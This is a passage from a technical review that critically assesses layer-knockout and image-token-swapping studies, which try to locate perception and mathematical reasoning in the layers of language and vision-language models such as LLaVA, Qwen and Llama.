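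There is also a case for zeroing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, used it as a deliberately aggressive test after finding that practical versions of mean ablation often failed to distinguish important groups of heads from unimportant ones. The choice of replacement may also matter less when only a few components are removed. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), replacing the components that a prediction depended on with zero, mean or resampled outputs gave results within seven percentage points of each other. But when those components were kept and everything else was replaced, the model kept its prediction in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampling.

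Neither Chen and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report replacing a module's output with its average, so their profiles combine the effect of losing information about the question with the effect of losing whatever the module adds to every input.

### Uniform filling on MathVista

Chen and colleagues replaced the weights in LLaVA's MLP and attention modules with 1/N, layer by layer, and measured accuracy on the General VQA and Math VQA parts of MathVista. Accuracy on both fell most when they changed the early-to-middle layers, by up to 25 points on General VQA and up to 10 points on Math VQA.

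The General VQA score fell by 25 points and the Math VQA score by 10, but the falls are closer as shares of the intact model's scores (51.7% and 25.4%), at 48% and 39%. These shares don't account for the points a model can get by guessing. If a model too damaged to use the picture would still score 15% on each half, General VQA could fall by at most 36.7 points and Math VQA by 10.4. The observed falls would then be 68% and 96% of the maximum, and the knockout would have done more damage to mathematics. The true minimum score is unknown and could differ between the two halves.

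Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in mathematical accuracy to LLaVA's weak reasoning, which they say makes it less sensitive to changes in its weights. A simpler explanation is a floor effect, since LLaVA answered few mathematical questions correctly to begin with and its accuracy had little room to fall. This effect would appear even if perception and mathematical questions depended on exactly the same layers.

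They attribute the importance of the early layers to the model's need to perceive an image accurately before it can answer any question about it. This is plausible, but early damage could also harm every task for other reasons. Because both halves of MathVista depend on the same region, the test cannot separate perception from mathematics. It also can't separate world knowledge from perception, because General VQA combines them. The experiment therefore gives little specific support to the claim that knowledge sits in the early layers.

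The result is also hard to reconcile with the claim that mathematical reasoning happens in the middle-to-late layers. If LLaVA did its mathematics there, disabling those layers should have hurt Math VQA badly, yet Chen and colleagues found them less important and "more robust to noise". Perhaps LLaVA does so little real reasoning on these questions that there was nothing to damage. The evidence for placing reasoning in the later layers comes from undoing the merge, not from disabling layers.

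Chen and colleagues repeated the uniform filling on LLaVA merged with Dart-Math. Disabling nearly any layer now lowered the Math VQA score by more than it had before the merge, which they interpret as reasoning ability having spread to all the layers. But the merged model started at 28.9% instead of 25.4%. If a knockout reduces both models to the same floor, the merged model's fall is 3.5 points larger. If it destroys the same fraction of correct answers in both, a 10-point fall becomes an 11.4-point one. The merged model's longer mathematical answers also give a damaged layer more opportunities to cause an error. Reasoning may have spread across the network, but one would also expect a higher starting score to produce larger falls for nearly every layer.

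### Layers that seem to do harm

Liu and colleagues first tested the same model, LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA3-8B, and found that the effect of zeroing depended heavily on which module they disabled. Zeroing the MLP of an early layer or the final layer made performance collapse on all tasks. Zeroing it in most middle layers caused no collapse but produced no notable gains. This agrees with measurements in the supplement to *INTERLACE*, a method for removing layers from VLMs. In two Qwen3-VL models, layers 15 to 25 changed the running vector least, and those beyond layer 30 changed it more.

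Filling an MLP uniformly with 1/N is nearly the same as zeroing it, so a similar collapse may explain some of the drops that Chen and colleagues found in early layers. The model may have been unable to write a coherent answer, whatever it perceived in the image. However, they don't mention a collapse at the final layer, where the same reasoning would predict one.

Liu and colleagues then focused on attention modules. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, 54.1% of tasks had at least one layer whose removal raised LLaVA's accuracy by more than 5%. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was 75.6%. They call such layers task-interfering and suggest that training on many kinds of data makes each layer a compromise, useful on average but harmful for some tasks.

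Work on text models uses similar labels. *PragWorld* (2025) tested language models on yes-or-no questions about conversations. It zeroed one MLP at a time and classified a layer as harmful if accuracy rose at all. Some layers will seem harmful by chance under such a low threshold. Liu and colleagues set a higher threshold, but their tasks are small.

MMMU's validation set has 30 questions per subject, so one answer is worth 3.3 points and a gain of more than 5 points takes two extra correct answers. (If the 5% is relative to the baseline, a single extra answer is often enough.) Suppose that zeroing a layer changes the marks on four of the 30 answers, and that each change is as likely to be an improvement as a loss. The net gain is two or more if at least three of the four are improvements, which has a probability of 5/16, or 31%. LLaVA has 32 layers, and the chance that at least one of them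 shows such a gain is

1 − (11/16)³² > 99.99%

This assumes that the layers behave independently. In reality, many knockouts probably change the same borderline answers, which makes the best layer less impressive.

By this calculation, almost every task should have an interfering layer, but only 54.1% did. One reason may be that most knockouts are harmful. Suppose that four out of five changed answers go from right to wrong. Each layer then has less than a 3% chance of showing a net gain of two or more answers, but at least one of the 32 layers does so for 59% of tasks. So picking the best layer for each task could produce the 54.1% even if every layer helps on average.

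### Testing the chosen layer on new questions

Liu and colleagues have a good reply to this objection, which is to choose the layer on one set of questions and test it on another. Their method, TaLo (Task-Adaptive Layer Knockout), takes 10, 15 or 20 questions from a task as a probe set, zeroes the attention module of each layer in turn, and selects the layer whose removal raises accuracy most. If several layers tie, it adds more probe questions, and if they still tie, it takes the latest layer. The selected layer then stays disabled while the model answers the remaining questions. A layer that did well on the probe set by luck should bring no gain here. The average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

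| Model | Tasks | 10 probe questions | 15 probe questions | 20 probe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA3-8B | 10 | +3.91 | +5.36 | +2.74 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 10 | +1.67 | +1.39 | −0.34 |
| InternVL2-26B | 8 | +3.16 | +2.43 | not reported |

Most of these averages are positive, and LLaVA's are hard to dismiss entirely. But Liu and colleagues selected the tasks, leaving out those whose profiles showed a loss for every layer and focusing on those where the intact model did poorly. The profiles probably included the questions later used for testing. If so, those questions had already influenced the choice of tasks, though not the choice of layer.

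A comparison on all six parts of MMStar avoids this selection. With 10 probe questions, zeroing raised LLaVA's accuracy by an average of only 0.32 points, while uniform filling lowered it by 0.53 and mean replacement by 1.14. If mean replacement is almost the same operation as zeroing, the gap of about 1.5 points between them may roughly indicate how much such an average can vary by chance. However, Liu and colleagues do not explain how they computed the mean, so the two operations may differ more than this assumes.

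The largest gains come from very small tasks. The paper highlights an improvement of 10.4 points for LLaVA on physical geography and one of 16.6 points for Qwen2-VL on maps, both from ScienceQA, a benchmark of school science questions. The reported percentages reveal the number of questions behind each gain:

| Model and task | Probe questions | Gain in points | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
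| LLaVA, physical geography | 15 | 10.4 | 3 of 29 |
| Qwen2-VL, maps | 15 | 16.6 | 7 of 42 |
| InternVL2, geography of the Americas | 10 | 10.0 | 2 of 20 |
| LLaVA, geography of the Americas | 10 | 20.0 | 4 of 20 |
| Qwen2-VL, force and motion | 20 | 17.6 | 3 of 17 |

Three random changes would all be improvements one time in eight, so the physical geography result means little by itself. Seven out of seven would happen by chance only once in 128 times, but the maps result is the largest of 60 in its table, which makes chance more plausible. It also depends on the probe set, since the gain on maps was one answer with 10 probe questions and zero with 20. Without maps, Qwen2-VL's average gain of 1.39 points becomes an average loss of 0.3 points over the other nine tasks.

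The gains on larger tasks are smaller but more convincing. On the instance reasoning part of MMStar, TaLo gave LLaVA exactly ten more correct answers out of 230 to 240 with each of the three probe set sizes. On the mathematical part, it gave six or seven more. The three tests share most of their questions and probably used the same layer, so they don't confirm the gains independently. Ten extra correct answers would be statistically significant only if zeroing the layer changed the marks on no more than about 26 answers. Still, when Liu and colleagues repeated the layer selection on 50 resampled probe sets for these two tasks, the chosen layers were concentrated in one region of the model for each task, and the region differed between the tasks, which pure noise would not produce.

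Liu and colleagues list layer 6 of 32, at a relative depth of 0.19, as the most harmful layer for mathematics. That would fit a model whose early attention does little for mathematics, but the gain from disabling the layer could be real and have nothing to do with mathematics. MMStar is multiple choice, and a knockout may change which option the model picks when it can't solve the question. Disabling a second layer seldom helped, and they conclude that few layers interfere.

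### Do mathematical tasks share a profile?

Liu and colleagues also compared whole profiles, which should be less sensitive to chance variation in any one layer. They computed profiles for nearly 100 tasks from six benchmarks, measured the correlation between each pair, and grouped the tasks into seven clusters. One cluster contains arithmetic, algebraic, geometric and statistical reasoning, numeric commonsense, geometry problems and mathematical word problems. They take the grouping as evidence that tasks requiring similar abilities depend on the same layers.

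This is weak evidence for a mathematical region, because all of these tasks come from MathVista, which labels each question by task and by the skills it requires. A single triangle problem can count as geometry problem solving, geometry reasoning and algebraic reasoning. Because these three "tasks" share questions, their profiles would correlate even if every entry were noise. MathVista was also the only one of the six benchmarks that was not entirely multiple choice, so its profiles may resemble one another because of the answer format.

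Math tasks from other benchmarks are a better test, and the result is discouraging. Tasks labelled "math", which presumably come from MMStar and MMMU, fell into two other clusters, one with image emotion, biology and geography, and the other with music and spatial relationships. The quantitative cluster also includes a task about cities and another about informational texts.

As a further check on their profiles, Liu and colleagues plotted the accuracy of each combination of task and layer under zeroing against its accuracy under uniform filling, and found strong correlations on all six benchmarks. But differences in task difficulty alone would produce a strong correlation, because easy tasks will have higher accuracy than hard ones under both methods, whichever layer is disabled. Correlating the changes in accuracy, v_i, would have removed the effect of difficulty and shown whether the two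 methods identify the same layers.

The profiles also differed markedly between LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2, even on identical tasks. Liu and colleagues consider this unsurprising because the models' different designs and training data led them to divide the work among their layers differently. If they are right, one model's profile is little help in predicting another's, and the layers that handle mathematics in LLaVA may not do so in other VLMs. Small test sets would also make the profiles differ, and it is hard to tell how much of the difference is real without repeated measurements of the same model.

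## Skipping whole layers on text-only mathematics

Every question in MathVista comes with a picture, so when a model with a skipped layer gets the volume of a measuring cup wrong, it may have miscalculated or misread the markings. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by stating the whole problem in words, without a picture. If skipping the layer still lowers accuracy, the model needed it for something other than seeing, though that could be reading the question rather than doing the mathematics. The experiment works with an ordinary language model or with a VLM that receives no image.

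Two text-only benchmarks appear in most of these studies. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH500 contains 500 competition problems from seven areas of mathematics. Models usually write out a worked solution, but only the final answer is scored.

The usual knockout is layer skipping, which passes a layer's input on as its output. This is the same as zeroing both of the layer's modules, including any bias terms. Chen et al. and Liu et al. instead disabled one module at a time.

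### Critical layers in Qwen and Llama

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) skipped each layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in turn and tested the resulting models on 1,000 GSM8K problems and all of MATH500. In Qwen, skipping layer 23 lowered accuracy most on both benchmarks, and skipping its neighbours caused smaller drops. In Llama, skipping layer 15 or 18 caused the largest drops. Skipping one of these critical layers lowered accuracy by 60 to 80%, in some cases almost to the level of guessing. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score is at most 1.6 percentage points, so drops this large can't be due to chance.

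Layer numbers start at zero, so layer 23 is the 24th of Qwen's 28 layers, at a relative depth of 0.86. Llama's critical layers are the 16th and 19th of 32, at 0.50 and 0.59. Chen and colleagues' phrase "middle-to-late layers" fits both models, although Qwen's layer 23 is much later in relative depth than Llama's critical layers.

For each model, Nepal and colleagues tested the base version and three models derived from it: one tuned to follow instructions, one distilled (trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model) and one trained by reinforcement learning. The same layers were critical in all four versions and at all five difficulty levels of MATH500. They conclude that pre-training fixes which layers matter for mathematics and that later training only refines them. This is not very surprising, because later training starts from an existing model's weights and usually changes them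 little.

If a language model's critical layers stay critical after fine-tuning, a VLM built on that model should depend on the same layers. LLaVA-NeXT is built on LLaMA 3, which is closely related to Llama-3.1, so its mathematics should depend heavily on layers 15 and 18. Chen and colleagues report no dependence that strong from uniform filling, perhaps because LLaVA solved too few of the problems with all its layers intact for a large drop to show.

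Skipping layer 1 in Qwen or either of the first two layers in Llama left the model unable to write coherent text. This damage is not evidence about mathematics in particular, and most of it came from removing the MLP, as in Liu and colleagues' tests on LLaVA.

Without a critical layer, by contrast, the models still write fluently. In one sample problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the task is to find how many hours she needs to read 120. With layer 23 skipped, Qwen correctly calculated that Joy reads 0.4 pages per minute and chose to divide 120 by 0.4, but it gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300 and the final answer as 30 hours instead of 5. With layer 15 skipped, Llama also planned the solution correctly but calculated 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96.

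### What the critical layers might do

To explain why these layers matter, Nepal and colleagues looked at how the running vectors of different tokens group together. They gave the models a single long prompt containing 14 MATH500 problems with solutions, sorted the tokens' vectors after the first layer into 50 clusters, and did the same after every later layer. They then compared each grouping with the first one using normalized mutual information:

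NMI(C, D) = I(C, D) / ((H(C) + H(D)) / 2)

Here H is the entropy of a grouping, which measures how much information it carries, and I is the information the two groupings share. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

The score fell sharply between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama, ranges that contain the critical layers. Earlier research had found that the first layers of a language model group similar tokens, such as numbers with numbers and operators with operators. Nepal and colleagues therefore conjecture that the critical layers mix tokens of different kinds, and that a model needs this mixing to work out how the numbers and operations in a problem relate.

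They present the analysis as exploratory, and the match is loose. Each range covers six layers, and removing most of these does much less damage. A low score also shows only that the grouping has changed, not that numbers are now grouped with operators.

Layer 23 also seems to matter outside mathematics. In a later study from the same group, *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) skipped single layers while the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B wrote code. Without layer 23, the model made many more bracket-matching errors. Perhaps this layer helps the model produce tokens that have to be exactly right, such as digits and brackets.

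### Mixed results for Qwen3 and Llama

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on LLaMA-3.1-8B and a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They skipped one layer at a time on GSM8K, with eight worked examples in the prompt. They report that accuracy dropped sharply in both models when they skipped a middle or deep layer.

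When Qwen3-8B was given one or four worked examples, the layers whose removal hurt it most included 6, 23 and 35, and the largest drops exceeded 50 percentage points. Song and colleagues describe these as mid-to-deep layers, but the model has 36 layers, numbered from 0, so layer 6 is at a relative depth of 0.19 and layer 35 is the last. Removing one of layer 35's 32 attention heads (the parallel units in an attention module) could lower the score by about 60 points. Because this is the final layer before the model picks a token, the removal might impair the model's ability to write out the answer rather than its ability to solve the problem.

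The results for LLaMA-3.1-8B are also hard to reconcile with each other. In another test, with chain-of-thought prompting, both this model and a distilled version of it were most sensitive to skipping shallow and middle layers, with drops of 60 points or more. The two descriptions of LLaMA overlap only in the middle layers, where Nepal and colleagues also found its critical layers.

Models trained for chain of thought withstood layer skipping better. Song and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with and without its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. They group the non-thinking version with LLaMA as weaker at chain of thought. Both modes use the same weights, so where the weights store mathematics can't explain any difference in robustness between them. A model that reasons at length may simply have more chances to correct a mistake.

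They also ran a donor replacement on the distilled LLaMA, overwriting the last matrix of each layer's attention module with the base model's version. The largest loss was about 6 points, a tenth of the largest loss from skipping a layer. A smaller loss is expected, because the replacement undid only what distillation had changed in one matrix and left the rest of the layer in place.

### Skipping layers in a vision-language model

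Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the same number of layers as its text-only ancestor Qwen2.5-7B, whose critical layer is layer 23. If the VLM kept that critical layer, skipping its late layers should hurt mathematics most. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found this pattern when it skipped each of the VLM's layers on GSM8K and MATH500 without any image. Of the early (layers 0 to 9), middle (10 to 18) and late (19 to 27) thirds of the model, the late third mattered most and the early third comparatively little.

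Li and colleagues compare this profile with one for vision, which peaks earlier. They obtained the vision profile by swapping image tokens instead of skipping layers, so the comparison is weaker than it would be if they had skipped layers for both.

A more immediate problem is that their settings for these experiments limit each answer to 128 tokens, whereas Nepal and colleagues allowed 8,000. Many solutions to competition problems need far more than 128 tokens, and a model that is cut off before its final answer gets no credit. The intact model would then score well below its real ability on MATH500, and the profile would mostly reflect problems with short solutions.

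The cap can also distort the comparison between layers, because skipping a layer may change how much the model writes. In the sample answers about Joy, the intact Qwen base model solved the problem in about 50 words, which would probably fit within 128 tokens. With layer 23 skipped, it took almost 120 words, and the cap would have cut off the last sentence even if the arithmetic had been right. This is only one answer, from the text model, but a layer could look important for mathematics because the model writes more without it. Li and colleagues could check this by reporting how many answers reached the limit for each skipped layer.

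### Why long answers exaggerate the damage

Even without a cap, longer answers offer more chances for an error. Suppose that skipping a certain layer gives each token a probability p of containing an error that ruins the answer, independently of the other tokens. The share of n-token answers that the knockout ruins is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A knockout that causes errors in 0.5% of tokens ruins 63% of 200-token solutions but only 1% of two-token answers. Mathematics therefore appears to depend on the layer while factual recall appears not to, even though the error rate per token is the same for both.

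Length also exaggerates differences between layers:

| Error rate per token | Ruined answers of 2 tokens | Ruined answers of 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 63% |
| 1% | 2% | 87% |

If skipping most layers causes a per-token error rate of 0.1% and skipping one particular layer causes 1%, accuracy on long answers drops sharply at that layer, while accuracy on short answers barely varies across layers. Nepal and colleagues found roughly this contrast between mathematics and factual recall, where skipping a layer lowered accuracy by at most 10 to 30%. They told the Qwen models to reason step by step on the mathematics and to answer the factual questions concisely, so the prompts created a difference in length. But they prompted the Llama base model to think step by step on both, and it had no critical layer for factual recall either.

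The formula can underestimate a model's performance, because models sometimes correct their own mistakes. It can also overestimate performance, because some failures need a long answer to develop. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed a single layer from s1.1-7B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-7B, and found that the model often got stuck. On one competition problem, it kept repeating the same statement about divisibility by 17. The researchers also varied Qwen3-8B's reasoning limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens on the same questions. The intact model improved with more reasoning, while versions missing two or three layers soon stopped improving.

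Song and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the way a model has to answer can change how much each layer matters. They tested Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. When they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to generate its answer, skipping middle and deeper layers also substantially lowered scores. The questions and models were the same, so the later layers mattered more because the model had to generate the answer.

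Yet length can't be the whole explanation. Shrestha and colleagues skipped single layers while three models summarized news articles, which also takes many tokens. Summary quality stayed largely stable, except when the skipped layer was one whose removal disrupted text of any kind. The comparison is imperfect, because a wrong digit does more damage to a calculation than a badly chosen word does to a summary.

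### Testing arithmetic one token at a time

A better control would stop errors from accumulating. One way is teacher forcing, in which the experimenter feeds the damaged model a correct solution and checks whether it predicts each next token. The model always continues from the correct text, so a mistake at one position can't affect the next. If skipping a layer harms the prediction of calculated digits much more than that of ordinary words, the layer matters for calculation and not just for writing. Another way is to ask for arithmetic with a one-token answer.

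Shrestha and colleagues ran the second kind of control. They skipped one layer at a time and checked whether the model ranked the correct digit first on 200 problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. Llama's accuracy dropped substantially when they skipped layers near the middle, and these drops corresponded to those on GSM8K. Because the models didn't write out solutions, errors couldn't accumulate, so Llama's middle layers must contribute something to arithmetic itself.

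Two studies of Llama-3-8B suggest what that contribution is. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave the model sums like 42 + 20 − 15 and looked for the smallest amount of computation that would still solve them. Up to layer 14, they could replace each token's vector with an average that carried no information about the other numbers. The last token then needed information from the other tokens only in layers 15 and 16, and later layers could finish the calculation using the last token alone. On sums of three numbers, this reduced model kept 99.5% of the intact model's correct answers, though only 71% on multiplication.

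In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) found nearly the same boundary for adding two numbers of up to three digits. Yan copied the last token's running vector from one problem into another. Copying it at any layer up to the 16th had no effect on the answer, but copying it at the 17th layer or later always made the model give the answer to the first problem. Disabling attention from the 17th layer to the end reduced accuracy to almost zero, while disabling it from the 18th layer to the end did not reduce accuracy. Yan counts layers from one, so the 17th is layer 16 in the numbering that Mamidanna and colleagues use.

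These results fit the critical layers of Llama-3.1-8B rather well. If layers 15 and 16 move the numbers to the last token, skipping layer 15 should interrupt the transfer. At layer 18, Nepal and colleagues found that removing the MLP caused almost all the damage and removing attention caused little, as one would expect if the numbers have already arrived and the model is computing the result. However, layer 16 should then be critical too, and they don't list it as critical. Perhaps the otherwise intact model can move the numbers by other routes when it loses that layer.

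The closest evidence to a teacher-forced test comes from *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, which examined Llama 3.1 70B as it processed fixed GSM8K text. Skipping almost any layer changed the model's prediction for the current token. But skipping a layer in the second half of the model only for earlier tokens had very little effect on later predictions. The damage from skipping a late layer therefore seems to be confined to the token the model is producing, and to reach later steps mainly when the model generates a wrong token that becomes part of its input. These errors can accumulate, which makes long answers fragile. The study measured changes in probability rather than correct answers and used only ten problems, so it doesn't show how much of the drop on GSM8K comes from this accumulation.

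Faulty arithmetic may also be a smaller part of the problem than the sample answers suggest. When Shrestha and colleagues removed seven layers from Qwen2.5-7B at once, its accuracy on the one-digit problems fell from 96% to 37%. Further training raised it to 74%. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact model and 100 from the retrained one. Answers with faulty arithmetic but sound reasoning rose from 14 to 23, while those with only faulty reasoning hardly changed, from 67 to 66. They take this to mean that calculation caused a larger share of the retrained model's failures.

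But the damaged model also gave far more wrong answers, scoring 29.4% on GSM8K compared with 89.4% for the intact model. Per 100 problems, the number with only reasoning errors therefore rose from about 7 to 47, and the number with only arithmetic errors from about 1.5 to 16. Roughly two thirds of the additional wrong answers came from failing to set up the problem or follow it through. Skipping seven layers may cause different kinds of harm than skipping one.

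None of these controls used a VLM. Running the test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B would take little compute, since skipping each of its 28 layers on 200 one-digit problems requires only 5,600 single-token predictions. It would show whether the last third of the model still matters for mathematics when answers are too short to be affected by the 128-token cap or accumulated errors.

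## Swapping or removing image tokens at chosen layers

A weight knockout affects every token that passes through the layer. If skipping layer 5 ruins an answer about a photograph, the layer may have been working on the photograph, the question or the answer. Researchers can separate these possibilities by leaving the weights alone and changing only how the model uses the image tokens. They can swap the image tokens for those of another picture, remove them, or stop other tokens from attending to them, at one layer or over a range of layers.

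These experiments test at which layers attention carries information from the image tokens to the question or answer tokens. This transfer is distinct from processing the image, since an early layer may convert visual features into a usable form long before other tokens use the result.

### Exchanging the image tokens of one layer

At every layer, a language model stores two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much attention the token receives, and the value holds the information that attention passes on. These vectors form the key-value cache, which lets the model generate each new token without processing the picture again. In *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2025) edited this cache so that it held one picture's vectors at a single layer and a different picture's vectors at all the others.

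They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as two blank canvases with different words on them. For each pair, they took the image tokens that one picture produced at a certain layer and put them in place of the other picture's image tokens at that layer. The remaining 27 layers kept the original. If the answer changed, the model must have drawn on the image tokens at that layer. The percentage of pairs for which this happened is the change rate, and Shi and colleagues measured it at each layer for four abilities:

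| Ability | The two images | What counts as a change | Most sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | A photograph of an object and a blank canvas | The model answers that the object is absent | 0 to 10, with some effect at almost all layers |
| Counting | Two scenes with different numbers of an object | The number changes | Near 12 (87.4%) |
| Grounding (drawing a box around an object) | The same object in two places | The box matches the object's place in the other image | 18 (100%) |
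| Reading text | Two words on blank canvases | The text changes | 22 (92.8%) |

Layer numbers start at zero, so the last three peaks are at relative depths of about 0.46, 0.68 and 0.82. Shi and colleagues found the same order in other VLMs, including the much older LLaVA-1.5. They conclude that each ability except recognition typically depends on two or three layers, and that the other layers contribute almost nothing.

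The grounding result is the most convincing because a change counted only if the model drew its box where the object stood in the other picture, which it is unlikely to do by accident. In the counting and text tests, any different answer qualified, so some of the changes may be plain errors. The recognition test is unusual because it swaps in a blank canvas, which removes everything in the photograph instead of changing one attribute. This may partly explain why so many layers seem to matter for recognition.

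The claim about two or three layers is less well supported. In their introduction, Shi and colleagues place counting in layers 14 to 16, which leaves out the peak near layer 12. When they later chose layers to fine-tune, they took every layer with a change rate above zero for counting, which gave them 12 of the 28 layers (10 to 17 and 20 to 23). The order of the abilities is probably more reliable than their exact positions.

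A high change rate also doesn't mean that the layer is necessary. Shi and colleagues found that removing the image tokens from a single layer, without replacing them, often changed the output too little to be informative. Neighbouring layers' image tokens presumably contain much the same information, so if those at layer 18 are removed, the model can still get an object's position from layer 17 or 19. But when the tokens swapped in at layer 18 give a different position, it overrides the one from the other layers. The swap therefore identifies layers whose image tokens can decide the answer.

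The swap may come too late to reveal every layer where the model uses the picture. Shi and colleagues describe it as a change to the cache during decoding, when the model generates its answer. By then the question tokens have normally passed through every layer with the original picture, and the swap doesn't change the information they took from it. If the experiment worked this way, the profile shows the layers where the answer tokens take information directly from the picture, but misses those where the question tokens did.

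### Why two swapping experiments disagree

Li and colleagues, who located text-only mathematics in the last third of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by skipping layers, used the same four kinds of image pair to profile vision across that model's layers. They report that recognition depends mainly on the early third (layers 0 to 9), while counting, grounding and reading text depend on the early and middle thirds (layers 0 to 18). This contradicts Shi and colleagues' result for reading text, which peaks at layer 22, in the late third.

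The two experiments differ in how many layers the swap affects. Shi and colleagues changed the cache at only one layer, so the next layer again had the original picture's image tokens. Li and colleagues replaced the image tokens' hidden states at the chosen layer. Each layer builds on the output of the one below, so the second picture stayed in place for the rest of the model.

A toy model with three layers shows why this matters. Suppose that the answer token reads the word in the picture at exactly one layer, and that the answer changes whenever that layer holds the other picture's image tokens. The change rates for swaps at layers 1, 2 and 3 are then:

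| Layer where the answer token reads the word | Swap confined to one layer | Swap that flows onward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 2 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 0% |
| 3 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

A confined swap gives a peak at the layer that reads the word. A swap that flows onward gives a plateau from the first layer through the layer that reads the word. Only layer 3 reads text, but all three layers have high values in the last row, so a high value there does not show that a layer reads text.

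This accounts for part of the disagreement. If Qwen2.5-VL reads counts near layer 12 and positions at layer 18, swaps that carry forward into later layers should produce plateaus that end in the middle third, and Li and colleagues do place both abilities in the early and middle thirds. But if the model reads text at layer 22, the plateau for text should continue into the late third, and they don't mention one. Their summary by thirds may hide it, because the plateau would cover only four of the nine late layers. The question tokens may also have received the word's information before layer 19, so later swaps couldn't change the answer. The layer at which the change rate for text drops would distinguish these explanations, and a drop after layer 22 would mean that the two studies agree.

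### Removing the image tokens from a layer onwards

Most benchmark questions don't come with a matching picture that differs in only one respect. For these, Shi and colleagues used token dropping, which removes the image tokens from a chosen layer onward. The model can then use only the image information that has already passed to other tokens. Since dropping affects every later layer, as Li and colleagues' swap does, it can be used to check where text reading takes place.

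The table shows the accuracy of two models with the image tokens removed from their last layers. POPE tests whether a model can tell if certain objects are present in a photograph. CV-Bench covers counting, depth, distance and spatial relations, and ChartQA contains questions about charts.

| Model and layers without image tokens | POPE | CV-Bench | TextVQA | ChartQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
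| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, none | 86.1 | 80.8 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 87.2 |
| last 4 of 28 | 86.3 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 82.7 | 87.4 |
| last 8 | 86.2 | 80.6 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 87.4 |
| last 12 | 79.5 | 69.1 | 13.8 | 17.4 | 87.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 86.4 | 56.2 | 47.2 | 22.0 | 68.8 |
| last 8 of 32 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 | 21.0 | 68.8 |
| last 16 | 86.0 | 53.7 | 18.1 | 15.9 | 68.7 |
| last 20 | 83.2 | 43.0 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 69.0 |
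| last 24 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 9.7 | 12.8 | 65.7 |

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the image tokens from the last four layers lowers the TextVQA score by 8.7 points, and extending the removal to layers 20 to 23 lowers it by another 58.8. The model therefore reads text mostly in layers 20 to 23, which agrees well with the swapping peak at layer 22. CV-Bench and POPE accuracy begin to fall only when the removal reaches layers 16 to 19, which include the grounding peak at layer 18.

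These figures favour Shi and colleagues' account of text reading over Li and colleagues'. If the question tokens had collected the text by layer 19, the model would not have needed image tokens from layer 20 onwards. However, the tasks differ. A photograph in TextVQA often contains more text than the question asks about, while the paired images contain a single word, which the question tokens may be able to collect earlier.

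LLaVA-1.5-7B loses these abilities in the same order but at different depths. Removing image tokens from its last eight layers lowers its TextVQA score by only 2.4 points, but it loses most of its ability to read text when the removal extends to layers 16 to 23. Those layers are at relative depths of roughly 0.5 to 0.75, compared with about 0.75 to 0.86 for layers 20 to 23 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The late layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B therefore correspond to layers closer to the middle of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

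LLaVA's POPE score of 38.1 is below the roughly 50% that guessing on yes-or-no questions should earn. The score is probably an F1 value, which falls towards zero when a model answers "no" to every question. A model that cannot detect the objects would be expected to answer this way. If so, LLaVA extracts much of the information it needs to confirm that an object is present in the image during layers 8 to 11.

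On ScienceQA, by contrast, LLaVA's accuracy drops by only 3.1 points when image tokens are removed from the last three quarters of its layers. Perhaps the first eight layers extract everything the questions require, but more likely the model can answer many of them without the image. High accuracy after the tokens are removed is therefore weak evidence for early perception unless the model does poorly on the same benchmark with no image.

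Qwen2.5-VL still reads text from the image in late layers, which makes it harder to locate mathematical reasoning. Its ChartQA score falls from 82.7% to 20.5% when layers 20 to 23 lose their image tokens, and ChartQA answers, like those to many MathVista questions, often depend on numbers printed in the image. Layer 23 is also the critical layer for mathematics in the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, so even at this depth, a lower score on mathematical questions with pictures may come from misread numbers instead of faulty arithmetic.

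### Locating objects and judging relations

Swapping Qwen2.5-VL's image tokens at layer 18 always moved the box it drew, but drawing a box is a narrower ability than understanding space, so this doesn't show that the model understands space at that layer. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model must locate two objects precisely before it can say where one is relative to the other. They used 614 photographs in which one object was to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another. They replaced the image tokens covering one of the objects with an average image embedding, which contains nothing specific to the picture, before the tokens entered the language model.

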